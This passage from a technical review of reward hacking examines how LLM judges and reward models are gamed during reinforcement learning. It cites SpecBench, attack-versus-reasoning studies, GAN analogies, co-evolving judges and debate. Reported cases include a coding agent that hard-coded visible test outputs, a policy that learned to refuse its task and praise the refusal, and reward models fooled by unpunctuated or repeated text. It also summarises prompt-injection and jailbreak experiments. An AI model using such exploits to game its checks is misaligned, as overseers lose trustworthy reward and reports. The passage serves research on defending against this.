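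The trend may partly reflect how Yao and colleagues measured it. The model that labelled the responses was more than 100 times the size of the smallest policy but only about seven times the size of the largest. If larger policies hide their hacking better, the labels would miss more of it, and the hacking rate would appear to fall.

### Longer tasks

Hidden tests avoid that problem. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a 1,500-line parser to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The agents saw a specification and a set of tests, each checking one feature, and revised their code over many steps. The researchers then ran hidden tests that used several features together, as the specification required. The gap between the two pass rates shows how much the visible tests overstated the program's quality.

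Nearly all the models passed nearly all the visible tests. Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, passed more of the hidden ones, so the gap between visible and hidden pass rates shrank with capability, though it remained above zero even for the best models. The gap grew with task length. At the 90th percentile, the threshold for the worst tenth of runs, it widened by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution. Length explains only part of the variation (R² = 0.21).

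The likely reason is that the judge did not grow with the task. The reference solutions for the longest tasks were about nine times as long as those for the shortest, averaging 45,600 lines against 5,100, but the number of visible tests was almost the same, 54 against 53. In one run, an agent that had to write a C compiler stored the expected outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. This passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search had already produced a real compiler that passed 43 percent of the hidden tests, but kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

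Adding tests that combined features cut the gap for an SQL database from 35 to 9 points but widened it for the C compiler by 25. Extra search did not close the gap either. In an earlier version of the study, which used code for graphics processors, Zhao and colleagues found that the difference between the share of tasks that improved on the visible measure and the share that really improved grew from 26.4 points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

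These agents searched against the tests without any reinforcement learning. Most of the gap came from programs whose features failed to work together, and deliberate cheating was rare. But the trend with length still affects how much compute the judge needs, because if developers use stronger policies for longer tasks, the judge has more to check per answer even when a stronger policy is no more likely to exploit it.

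The difference from the traffic agents may depend on what earns the most reward. In SpecBench, a correct program passes every visible test, so a more capable agent is more likely to find an honest way to the top score. The traffic simulation gave a dishonest plan a higher score than any honest one, so a better optimizer was more likely to reach it. Giving the judge a larger lead over the policy would not have changed that, because the formula would still have measured the wrong thing. Policy size may also not matter in some settings, as in Gao and colleagues' comparison of two policy sizes, although Wang notes that they mention contradictory internal findings.

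### A grid that would separate the two accounts

Wang lists what a stronger test would need, including both policies against every judge, at least three sizes from two or more new families, a judge smaller than the policy from the policy's own family, and a second task. More than two policy sizes would help most, because the two accounts make different predictions only when the policy changes. With about five sizes each of policy and judge, researchers could fit

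log T = c + a·J − b·P

where T is the number of rollouts before the judge is fooled, J is the judge's skill and P is the policy's skill, both in log-odds. If only the judge's accuracy matters, b is zero. If the lead sets the pace, a and b are equal.

The policies should start with about the same share of correct answers. Otherwise, a weak policy's shortage of correct answers would look like an effect of the judge's lead. Researchers could match the shares by giving stronger policies harder problems, but those problems are also harder to judge, so they would have to measure J separately for each combination. Each policy would also need a run with rewards based on the known correct answers, to show that it could have learned something. Some of the judges should reason at different lengths.

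Such an experiment is practical at small scale. For each new combination with the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, Wang needed 2.5 to 4.4 hours on an A100 graphics processor to complete four runs of 200 steps. At that rate, 25 combinations would take about 60 to 110 hours, although larger policies and judges that reason would take considerably longer.

Developers need to know how much the judge's skill has to rise for each unit the policy gains, and the ratio b/a would give that amount. If the ratio were near zero, they could keep the same judge for a stronger policy. If it were near one, the judge would have to improve at the same rate as the policy. If it were above one, as the slopes in Backdoor Code suggest, the judge would have to improve faster than the policy.

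## How much defence compute offsets a given attack

Security researchers have studied a contest similar to the one between a policy and its judge. An attacker alters the text or image a model receives, and the researchers measure how often the attack works as each side uses more compute. The defender can have the model reason for longer when it answers, or train it beforehand on attacked examples. For a judge, longer reasoning adds compute to every verdict, while the extra training is done once.

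### Attacker effort against reasoning time

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) varied both the attacker's effort and how long two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned. They did not train the models against the attacks. In the simplest tasks, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker won if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as 42 or the correct answer plus one. Depending on the attack, they measured the attacker's effort by the length of the misleading passage or by the number of tries an attacking language model made, up to 25.

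Attacks succeeded more often as attackers put in more effort, but at any fixed level of effort the success rate fell toward zero as the model's reasoning compute grew. In some cases the success rate rose first, apparently because a model needs a little reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions. Instructions planted in web pages also stopped working in most settings once the model reasoned for long enough.

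Forty people then tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning compute, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 tries per success at the lowest level, 22.6 at the highest, and 16.8, 15.6 and 15.9 at the levels in between. Each average comes from only 20 successes and is uncertain by a fifth or more, so only the gap between the lowest and highest levels means much. Of the prompts that had worked at other levels, 36 percent worked when reused at the lowest level and 19 percent at the highest.

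A success rate that tends to zero is an encouraging sign that more thinking can protect a judge. But how fast judge compute must grow with optimization pressure depends on how fast that rate falls, and doubling the number of tries a person needs is a modest gain.

### Where longer reasoning did not help

The clearest exception was a task with vague rules. Attackers tried to obtain information that might help someone do harm, and at every compute level they soon found a wording whose answer did not clearly break the rules. Zaremba and colleagues compare the rules to a law and the model to a court, which can apply a clear law better with more thinking time but cannot remove the law's loopholes. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics also had a loophole, because they gave almost no weight to false statements.

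Altered images were another exception. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that attacks on a version of o1 that accepts images succeeded 46 percent of the time at first and still succeeded 39 percent of the time at the highest compute level shown.

Attacks can also target the amount of reasoning. Some made o1-mini reason less than usual, which left it easier to fool, though o1-preview resisted them better. At all but the lowest compute setting, attacks also succeeded more often on the 5 percent of cases with the most reasoning than on typical ones. Developers could therefore track the length of a judge's reasoning during training and treat a sudden drop or jump as a warning, without needing a gold reward.

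### Open models, and reasoning the attacker can read

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the comparison on 12 open models by forcing each to reason for a set number of tokens, from 100 to 16,000. Between the smallest and largest budgets, QwQ-32B went from ignoring planted instructions about 35 percent of the time to 75 percent, and from protecting a secret in its prompt about 60 percent of the time to 80 percent. Longer reasoning hardly changed how the models handled plainly harmful requests.

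These figures give an estimate of the exchange rate between search and reasoning tokens. As the reasoning budget rose 160-fold, the failure rate fell from 65 to 25 percent for planted instructions and from 40 to 20 percent for secrets. Under the polynomial law, that gives a ≈ 0.19 and a ≈ 0.14, close to the 0.2 implied by Liu and colleagues' effort levels. Offsetting a doubling of search would then take about 40 times as many reasoning tokens for planted instructions and 160 times as many for secrets. The estimate is crude because the attacks came from fixed collections and did not adapt to the budget. Zaremba and colleagues' results suggest that stronger models do much better when the rules are clear.

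Other tests of reasoning also give partial support. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared small Qwen3 judges with and without thinking. For less than twice the compute, the thinking judges were about 10 percentage points more accurate, and about 6 percent more consistent when researchers introduced biases such as reordering the answers. The study did not search for answers that would fool the judges, however. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) put nine reasoning models under repeated pressure to change their answers. Most did better than models without reasoning, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine.

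Wu and colleagues had at first checked only the final output for failures. When they also counted malicious content anywhere in the reasoning, more thinking made models less robust. One model with 14 billion parameters resisted planted instructions about 90 percent of the time with 100 reasoning tokens and less than 20 percent of the time with 16,000. The search calculation explains this too, with tokens in place of tries, since each extra token is another chance for malicious content to appear.

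This reversal matters when an attacker wants something that the reasoning may contain, such as a password. Wu and colleagues say it matters less for planted instructions, where the attacker usually wants to change the final output. A judge faces the second kind of attack, because the policy earns nothing when the judge considers a bad idea and then rejects it. The reversal is therefore not evidence that longer reasoning makes a judge easier to exploit.

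Judges that use tools are a partial exception, because they can act before they reach a verdict. When Wu and colleagues simulated tool use, one model resisted every attempt to trigger an unsafe call with 100 tokens of reasoning, but only about 87 percent of attempts with 8,000. A judge that runs code or opens files while it reasons could be vulnerable in the same way.

### What a policy learns from a score alone

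In GRPO and similar methods, the policy receives only the judge's score, not its written reasoning. A score from 0 to 9 carries at most 3.3 bits of information and a pass/fail verdict at most one, whereas a written critique can identify the step that failed or the phrase that raised the score. A policy that could read critiques would probably need far fewer tries to find a weakness in the judge.

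Hiding the judge's reasoning from the policy slows its search for exploits but doesn't stop it. The policy that learned to refuse its task and praise the refusal was trained against a judge that reasoned before scoring, and the scores were enough for it to learn this. Huang and colleagues worry that a confident opening can steer what the judge writes next. This also applies when the policy never sees the judge's text, because it can try such openings and keep those that score well. Over 1.2 million graded answers, scores from 0 to 9 can give the policy up to about 4 million bits of information.

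Some training setups show the policy more of the judge's output. A developer may return the judge's comments so that the policy can revise its answer, or train the policy to imitate text that contains a judge's reasoning. A policy that starts as a copy of the judge can also produce similar reasoning without seeing the judge's. None of these studies compared policies trained with and without access to the reasoning, so how much access matters is unknown.

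### Thinking helps more after the right training

McDonald and colleagues hypothesized that extra compute stops some attacks and not others because it helps more when the parts of the attacked input resemble the model's training data. They tested this on models that answer questions about images, using a search that altered each image step by step until the model gave a chosen wrong answer. To add compute, they put a correct description in the prompt, told the model to trust it over the image, and repeated it up to five times.

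| Earlier training on attacked images | Steps to fool the model, no description | Steps with five repetitions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 | 1.2 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 | 2.5 |

The extensively trained model was harder to fool at the start and gained the most from the extra compute. On a separate set of attacked images, step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy from 62 to 73 percent. The same reasoning raised the accuracy of a 90-billion-parameter model without extensive training only from 27.0 to 27.5 percent, so size did not substitute for training.

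Repeating a sentence is a poor imitation of thinking, and the averages cover only 12 combinations of image and question. McDonald and colleagues also tested a reasoning model with 20 billion parameters. Thousands of extra reasoning tokens made it notably more robust only after the researchers had retrained the part that processes images on attacked examples.

If the hypothesis holds for judges, longer thinking will help least on the strange answers that a policy reaches late in training, when it is most needed. Fine-tuning a judge on known exploits, as Zhao and colleagues did with empty openers, might then make the judge's subsequent thinking more effective. Nobody has tested fine-tuning and longer thinking together under reinforcement learning.

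### Compute that the defender uses once

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested adversarial training as a defence. They repeatedly attacked text classifiers and trained them on the attacked examples with the correct labels. The classifiers had between 7.6 million and 11.6 billion parameters and performed tasks such as spam detection.

For each model size, Howe and colleagues plotted the attack compute needed for a 2 percent success rate against the compute used for adversarial training, both on logarithmic scales. The slope was below 1 at every size, so the attacker gained when both sides doubled their compute. With a slope of 0.5, for example, the developer would have to quadruple training compute each time the attacker doubled attack compute. The curves shifted in the defender's favour as models grew, and Howe and colleagues extrapolate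 from this to suggest that very large models might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. Without adversarial training, however, larger models were not reliably harder to attack.

The slope also doesn't show the large difference in starting levels. On the spam task, an attack that used about a millionth of the model's original training compute on each example succeeded half the time. Adversarial training with 0.001 percent of the original training compute cut the success rate to under 10 percent. That one-time training used about as much compute as attacking ten examples. A judge would have less of an advantage, because Howe and colleagues' attacker had to start again for each example, while a policy that learns an exploit on one prompt can use it on others with no further search.

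*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalyses the same experiments to estimate how the compute needed for adversarial training depends on model size. Reducing attack success to 10 percent took compute proportional to N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (95 percent interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times as much compute, which was a smaller share of its original training compute. Canale registered the analysis in advance, which makes it more credible, but it covers only one kind of attack, with the same number of steps at every model size, so it doesn't show how the compute needed grows with the strength of the attack. A larger judge would also need more compute for every verdict, in proportion to its size.

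Comparing attacks on a judge by FLOPs can mislead, because FLOPs include the compute used to run the judge. Rollouts are a better measure of search. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the compute an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. Between models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, that compute rose 20-fold for one attack and 2.8-fold for another. But each query to the larger model takes 14 times as much arithmetic, so most of the 20-fold rise comes from running the target rather than from extra tries. An outside attacker has to supply that compute. In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies it for both the policy and the judge, so a judge isn't safer just because it takes more compute to query.

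### What changes when the attacker is a policy

The attacking language model in Zaremba and colleagues' tests had at most 25 tries, with feedback after each, while a training run may make millions and reinforces whatever works. An exploit that succeeds once in 10,000 tries has only a 0.25 percent chance of appearing in 25, so tests can find a success rate near zero and still miss it. In the runs of Lyu and colleagues, patterns needed a few hundred rewards to take over, and a policy could earn that many from such an exploit within a few million rollouts.

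The tasks also differ. In the math tests, the model could answer correctly without using the attacker's passage, so longer reasoning only had to help it ignore the passage. A judge has to grade the policy's answer, so it must find the flaw in it, which is harder. The model couldn't ignore the altered images either, and extra compute helped little against them. Clear criteria may compensate, since longer reasoning did help when the model had unambiguous rules to apply, even though the attacker wrote the whole prompt.

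Some attack results rely on a language model to decide whether the attack succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that such judges performed close to chance on attacked outputs. People did not rate the outputs as more harmful when the attacks were optimized further, and the researchers suspect that the search was optimizing for noise in the judge's scores. That resembles overoptimization, but it also means that success rates scored this way may not measure real harm. The math tests avoid this problem because each has one correct answer.

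In other respects, the attack studies may be too pessimistic about judges. Some of their attackers could use the target model's parameters to calculate which change would do the most damage, which a policy trained only on scores cannot do. Attackers also gain nothing from honest work, whereas a policy earns reward for right answers and may never need an exploit.

### Measuring the exchange for a judge

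Training policies against one judge at several thinking budgets would test the growth laws and also measure this exchange directly. Researchers would count the rollouts before the judge accepts, say, half of the wrong answers, and plot that count against the budget on log-log axes. The slope would be the exponent a.

Each judge budget needs two policies. One would train on the judge's score as usual. The other would earn reward only for wrong answers that the judge accepts, which would show how the judge performs close to the worst case. Replaying the exploits found at one budget against the judge at the other budgets, as Zaremba and colleagues did with their prompts, would show which errors more thinking removes.

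Canale's formula for precision gives an estimate of how many runs this would take. With five budgets spread over a hundredfold range, the 95 percent interval for the slope extends about 0.87σ on either side, where σ is the scatter in the natural logarithm of the results. The range of rewards in Lyu and colleagues' runs suggests that σ is about 0.4. The slope would be uncertain by about 0.35, which is precise enough to distinguish 0.2 from 1 but not from 0.4. Four runs at each budget would roughly halve the uncertainty if the scatter comes from chance. If a judge survives a whole run, the result is only a lower limit, and the analysis should treat it as one.

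Canale also recommends testing with both a fixed attacker and one that grows with the target. For judges, that means repeating the series with a policy as large as the judge. A further series could show the policy the judge's reasoning after each answer. The reduction in rollouts needed to game the judge would show how much protection hiding the reasoning had provided.

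## What generative adversarial networks show about keeping two sides in balance

In most attack studies, one side learns or searches while the other stays fixed. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a well-studied design that Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, two neural networks learn at once. The generator turns random numbers into an output such as an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given image is real rather than generated. If the generator stands for the policy and the discriminator for the judge, GANs test the Qwen Team's proposal that the judge should evolve along with the policy.

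### How the two networks train

Training alternates between two updates:

1. The discriminator receives a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones. An update raises its estimates for the real images and lowers them for the generated ones.
2. The generator produces new images, and the discriminator scores them. An update changes the generator's parameters in whatever direction raises those scores.

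Both updates work on the same quantity, which the discriminator (D) maximizes and the generator (G) minimizes:

min over G, max over D of E_real[log D(x)] + E_gen[log(1 − D(x))]

E_real is an average over real images, E_gen is an average over generated ones, and D(x) is the discriminator's estimate for image x. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

D(x) = P_real(x) / (P_real(x) + P_gen(x))

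If an image is three times as common among real images as among generated ones, the discriminator's output D(x) is 0.75, and the generator gains by producing that image more often. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, a 2019 paper, describes the end point, where the real and generated distributions match and the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every image.

The generator cannot keep scoring well by always producing its highest-scoring image, because the discriminator keeps learning. If developers froze the discriminator, that would be the generator's best strategy, since its average score cannot exceed the score of its highest-scoring image. This would be an extreme case of overoptimization. Once the discriminator resumed training, it would lower its score for that image, which would be far too common among the generated ones.

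### When one network gets too far ahead

A discriminator that is too good can stop the generator from learning. The discriminator's estimated probability that an image is real is D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is an unbounded score. The term the generator minimizes, log(1 − D), changes at the rate −D as s changes. The generator's signal is therefore 500 times weaker when the discriminator is almost certain that an image is fake (D = 0.001) than when it is unsure (D = 0.5). Martin Arjovsky and Léon Bottou analyzed this problem of vanishing gradients in 2017. Developers often replace the generator's term with one whose gradient doesn't vanish in this way, but that can make training unstable.

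The problem arises when real and generated images hardly overlap, because a perfect discriminator can then separate them without indicating which generated images are nearly right. With the best possible discriminator, the GAN objective measures a distance called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which reaches its maximum, log 2, whenever two distributions don't overlap. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) shows that the divergence is log 2 even between a bell-shaped distribution and a finite sample drawn from it.

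GRPO has a related weakness when a judge gives every response in a group a low score. It rescales the scores within each group, so scores between 0.001 and 0.002 produce the same weights as scores a hundred times larger. The update doesn't shrink, but it may depend mostly on noise in the judge's scores.

If the discriminator is too weak, the generator can fool it without matching the real data. Arora and his co-authors calculated how few distinct samples a generator needs to fool a discriminator of a given size.

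### What a discriminator of limited size can miss

Suppose a discriminator has p parameters, and a generator only reproduces m real images it has memorized. The discriminator can detect the memorization only if its average output on those m images differs from its average output on all real images by more than some ε.

For any one discriminator, the probability of such a difference in a random sample falls roughly as e^(−mε²). The generator has to fool every discriminator of that size, but there are only so many that behave differently. If developers round each parameter to one of about p/ε values, the output barely changes, so there are about (p/ε)^p meaningfully different discriminators. The total probability that any of them notices is therefore small once m exceeds a constant times

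p × log(p/ε) / ε²

A generator with that many distinct images can fool every discriminator with p parameters at once. Training the discriminator on more real images does not help, because its size limits what it can detect.

For a discriminator with a billion parameters and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 2.3 trillion images, leaving out the constant. The formula's number is always enough to fool the discriminator, but a generator may need far fewer to fool the one that training actually produces.

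The memorized images in this theorem are real data, so the generator's output lacks variety, not quality. For a policy that solves math problems, the equivalent would be to give the same correct solution each time, which is not a fault. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a judge with p parameters must accept wrong answers. It suggests that a judge's size matters most when developers want variety, as in creative writing, and that the size needed to detect a lack of variety grows almost in proportion to the variety required. The length of the training run doesn't appear in the formula.

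The theorem also limits what we can conclude from a balanced game. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that when a discriminator is reduced to guessing, the generated data may match the real data, or that kind of discriminator may be too weak to detect the difference. Similarly, when a judge can no longer find fault with a policy's answers, the answers may have no faults left, or the judge may be unable to find those that remain.

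### How developers kept the networks close

Developers of GANs found several ways to keep either network from overpowering the other. Some developers update the discriminator several times for each generator update, so that its estimates reflect what the generator currently produces. In 2017, Martin Heusel and colleagues proposed separate learning rates, which let the discriminator adapt faster without extra updates. Spectral normalization limits how much each layer can amplify changes in its input, so the discriminator's score can't change abruptly between similar images. BigGAN, a large image generator from 2018, combined all three methods, with two discriminator updates per generator update and two networks of broadly similar size.

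These methods control how fast the discriminator learns and how smoothly its scores vary. None requires the discriminator to use more compute per image late in training than at the start.

Extra capacity helped in one of Arora and colleagues' experiments, but how they added it mattered. They trained five generators and five discriminators together on small photographs, which scored 7.72 on an automatic measure of image quality and variety. A single pair scored 7.16, and a single pair with about five times as many parameters scored 7.34. Real photographs scored 11.24.

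### Where the comparison breaks down

Developers can label a GAN discriminator's training images automatically, because they know which came from the dataset and which the generator made. A judge has to separate good answers from bad ones, and the policy produces both, so labelling everything from the policy as bad would teach the judge to penalize correct answers too. The labels have to come from a source other than the policy and the judge, such as a person, a test or a proof checker.

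The generator also gets more information from the discriminator than a policy gets from a judge. The generator's update uses the gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to every pixel, which shows how to change the image to raise the score. A policy's update uses only the judge's scores, which makes a judge harder to exploit than a discriminator with the same flaws.

The third difference, which puts the judge at a disadvantage, is that a GAN discriminator keeps learning throughout training, while developers freeze most judges. GANs are therefore weak evidence that a large enough frozen judge can resist gaming, and better evidence about what happens when developers keep retraining the judge.

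*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, a 2025 paper on models that accompany live musicians, reports that updating the discriminator, which acts as the judge, along with the policy keeps changing the reward and destabilizes training. There may also be no point at which both sides settle. Arora and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors, where every fixed choice loses to another. A policy could likewise switch to a second exploit as the judge learns to catch the first, then return to the first after the judge has forgotten it.

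### Judges that learn from reference answers

One way around the label problem is to copy GANs and train the judge to tell the policy's answers from a set of good reference answers. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) used such a judge as the policy's only source of reward. The judge is given the question and the final answer but not the policy's reasoning, and the reward is the judge's estimate of the probability that the answer is a reference answer.

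To keep the judge from getting too far ahead of the policy, they skipped its update whenever its recent accuracy exceeded a threshold, but never for too many steps in a row. In their last experiment, they also showed the judge some of the policy's older answers so that it would still detect earlier tricks, and they computed rewards with a slowly changing average of the judge's weights.

The method was tested on tasks with exact checkers, which were used only for evaluation. On multiplying four-digit numbers, training with judges of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters gave about the same accuracy as training on the exact reward. On a version of the Countdown puzzle in which the policy writes its solution into a Python file, training with a 32-billion-parameter judge gave better results than the exact reward after 4,000 steps. With the policy kept the same size, larger judges and longer joint training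 both helped.

The comparison somewhat favors the method, because Bou and colleagues trained with it for longer than with the exact reward and report each method's best accuracy at any point in training. Still, a judge that outputs a one-token verdict and never receives correctness labels for the policy's answers provided a usable reward over thousands of steps.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) found in *Right in the Right Way* that this approach can also fail. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to fix bugs in Python programs. When the only reward came from a discriminator that had learned to recognize human fixes, the policy made small, human-looking edits but its accuracy did not improve. They suggest that a discriminator picks up the style of an edit more easily than its correctness. Bou and colleagues attribute their better results to larger judges and longer training, but the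 tasks also differ, since arithmetic answers vary little in style.

Damani and his co-authors got better results when they multiplied the discriminator's probability by the result of the unit tests. A fix that fails the tests gets no reward, and a fix that passes gets more if it looks human-written. Accuracy rose from 50 to 65 percent and the edits stayed small, whereas training on the tests alone taught the policy to rewrite whole functions.

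Multiplying the checker's score by the discriminator's also helped when the checker was flawed. On a Countdown task with a checker that the policy could cheat, training on the checker alone led the policy to cheat. With the discriminator, true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent and cheating was rare. An exploit that passes the checker still earns little reward if the discriminator classifies it as something no person would write.

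Reference answers limit this method. A discriminator penalizes any answer that looks different from the references, including a better one. Damani and colleagues reduce this problem by giving the discriminator only the features they want the policy to imitate. The references must also be good, and a collection of answers that satisfied people may contain the same mistakes a judge would miss.

### Judges that learn from an outside checker

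Another source of labels is a checker that is reliable about some answers but not all. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used a program that compares math answers with a reference. Of the answers the program accepted, 96 percent were correct, but it recognized only 63 percent of all correct answers, often because it couldn't read an unusual format. The paper's judge, a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters, is more flexible about format but can be exploited.

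In each training step, the judge scores the policy's answers and the researchers update the policy. They then pick one answer that the program has confirmed and have a second language model rewrite it to end in a wrong result. They update the judge to score the confirmed answer above the altered one.

They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways and averaged its accuracy over five sets of math problems:

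| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 38.5% |
| Frozen judge | 24.8% |
| Program alone | 42.2% |
| Judge updated during training | 42.7% |

Updating the judge prevented the collapse, but the result was only half a point better than with the program alone. Developers gain little from the judge where a good program exists. The method would be more valuable where the program can confirm only a few answers, but Hong and his co-authors did not test that case.

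The frozen judge was 89.4 percent accurate on a standard benchmark and the updated one stayed near 89.7 percent throughout training, so accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't explain the difference. In a second experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the frozen judge's scores jumped to nearly 1.0 at around step 120 while true accuracy fell. The updated judge's scores stayed around 0.5. The wrong answers used to update the judge were not the policy's own exploits, so it may have benefited mainly from seeing correct answers in the policy's current style, or from changing before the policy could settle on one weakness.

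*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a narrower job. The judge is a critic that reads an answer and names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a false date in a biography or an input that would break a program. An outside validator then checks only that point. If the critic is right, it earns a reward of 1 and the policy earns 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed.

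An answer is fully correct only if it meets every criterion, so its quality equals its score on its worst criterion. A perfect critic would always find that criterion, so checking it alone would be as good as checking them all. The saving grows with length, because four-sentence biographies contained about 17 separate facts on average and eight-sentence ones about 30, but the validator checks one proposal at a time in both cases.

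In eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter policy, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3 to 88.9 percent. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7 percent and needed 5.7 times as many validator calls. In a repeat with a smaller policy and three random seeds, the two methods averaged 83.1 and 79.3 percent, respectively. Gains were smaller on programming problems, where the average score over several benchmarks rose from 55.1 to 56.6. Training on test results reached 55.9 and ran about 40 times as many tests.

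These counts leave out the compute used by the critic, a language model as large as the policy. The critic writes a short explanation with each criticism, and in the biography task it proposed four criticisms per answer. Wu and colleagues report needing fewer validator calls, which matters most when each check requires a Wikipedia search or a person's time.

Another experiment froze the critic to test whether it needed to learn. On programming problems, the share of the frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39 percent. On biographies, the policy trained with the frozen critic learned to state fewer facts. It gave 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training, while the policy with the trained critic gave 21.6. The share of its facts that were correct was slightly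 higher, at 82.5 percent against 81.7.

Retraining depends on the validator, since replacing its verdicts with random ones left the policy slightly worse than when it started. A survey by Wang and colleagues draws a similar conclusion from a method in which a model generates its own reward signals, because those signals needed human preference data to stay reliable. The survey also warns that a policy and a judge that learn together can settle on a new form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. An outside check makes that less likely, but only for errors it can detect.

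### Hardening a judge before training

Developers can also do the adversarial training in advance, then freeze the judge. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking policy. The attacker is rewarded for answers that the target judge scores highly but a second judge scores very poorly, since strong disagreement often means the answer is bad.

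The attacks worked on three leading reward models, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. According to human evaluators, the attacker produced an answer that the reward model wrongly preferred in 100, 83 and 79 percent of cases. The largest model gave high scores to text without punctuation, and the smallest to answers that repeated the prompt. Greater size gave little protection against a search aimed at each model's weaknesses.

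The researchers hardened an 8-billion-parameter judge by adding about 1,000 of these attacks to its training data as examples of bad answers, retraining it from scratch and attacking it again. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Policies trained against the hardened judge kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary judge. Their best quality was only slightly higher, so hardening mostly delays or prevents the decline in quality.

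The whole process took 672 hours on A100 GPUs, three times the 224 hours of ordinary training. A round of hardening takes about as much compute as the ordinary run because the attacker needs as much training as the policy. Once hardened, the judge uses no more compute per verdict than before.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) warned that adversarial training might need more human feedback than developers can afford. Bukharin and colleagues avoid this by labelling the attacks automatically, but their method misses any bad answer that both judges like. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks also made the final policy worse. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained against hardened reward models drifted less from their starting point, but raising the strength of adversarial training from medium to high did not significantly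 increase how often an LLM judge preferred their answers.

### Training compute or compute per answer

The GAN discriminator keeps up by learning, so the comparison supports spending compute on updating the judge. Updating adds a fixed amount of compute per rollout throughout training. For a judge like the one Bou and colleagues trained, which reads an answer and gives its verdict in one token, scoring takes one forward pass. Training on one example takes the compute of about three forward passes, by the common rule of thumb that a backward pass takes twice the compute of a forward pass. Each rollout adds up to two training examples (the policy's answer and a reference), so scoring and training together take the compute of at most about seven forward passes per rollout.

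For a 200-token answer, six extra passes take about as much arithmetic as letting the judge write 1,200 tokens of reasoning, which is somewhat more than the high-effort judge of Liu and colleagues wrote on average. A developer could therefore use the same added compute either to train the judge or to let it reason at greater length. None of these studies compared the two at equal compute.

However, the judge has to learn to reject an exploit before it takes over. Based on the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, an exploit that earns five rewards per step would take over within about 50 to 160 steps, and sooner as it spreads. Larger batches shorten that time because the exploit earns more rewards in each step, but a longer run doesn't. Developers would have to get labels for the suspicious answers within the same number of steps.

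Compute per answer can affect what a judge learns. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained judges to pick the correct program from a short list without running any of them. Combining several verdicts from a judge brought modest gains, which did not make up for leaving out any of the main parts of its training. Reasoning before the verdict was the most important of these parts for judges with 14 billion parameters, but smaller judges gained little from it. The judges chose among programs from fixed collections, including some altered to mislead them, but did not face a policy that was learning to exploit them.

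## Whether critics and debate can stand in for a larger judge

A retrained judge needs labels, and a judge that reasons for longer needs more compute for every verdict. Another proposal uses the policy's own ability, which grows during training. A second copy of the policy searches each answer for mistakes, so the judge only has to decide whether the objections are right. The critic in RLAC worked this way, but an outside validator decided whether its objections were right, whereas in debate the judge has to decide.

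### Settling a question by checking one step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models on a zero-sum game. Two players each answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then a judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Bob disputes the claim, and Alice has to split it into parts that add up:

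1. Alice claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the three.
2. Alice claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the two.
3. Alice claims one prime from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob disputes the second of these.
4. Alice claims that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob disputes 15.

The judge checks that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins. A wrong total always has at least one wrong part, so Bob can always find one to dispute. If Alice had given the right total, she could have answered every challenge truthfully. The judge does one addition per round and tests one number for primality. Counting the primes below about a trillion would take 40 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number.

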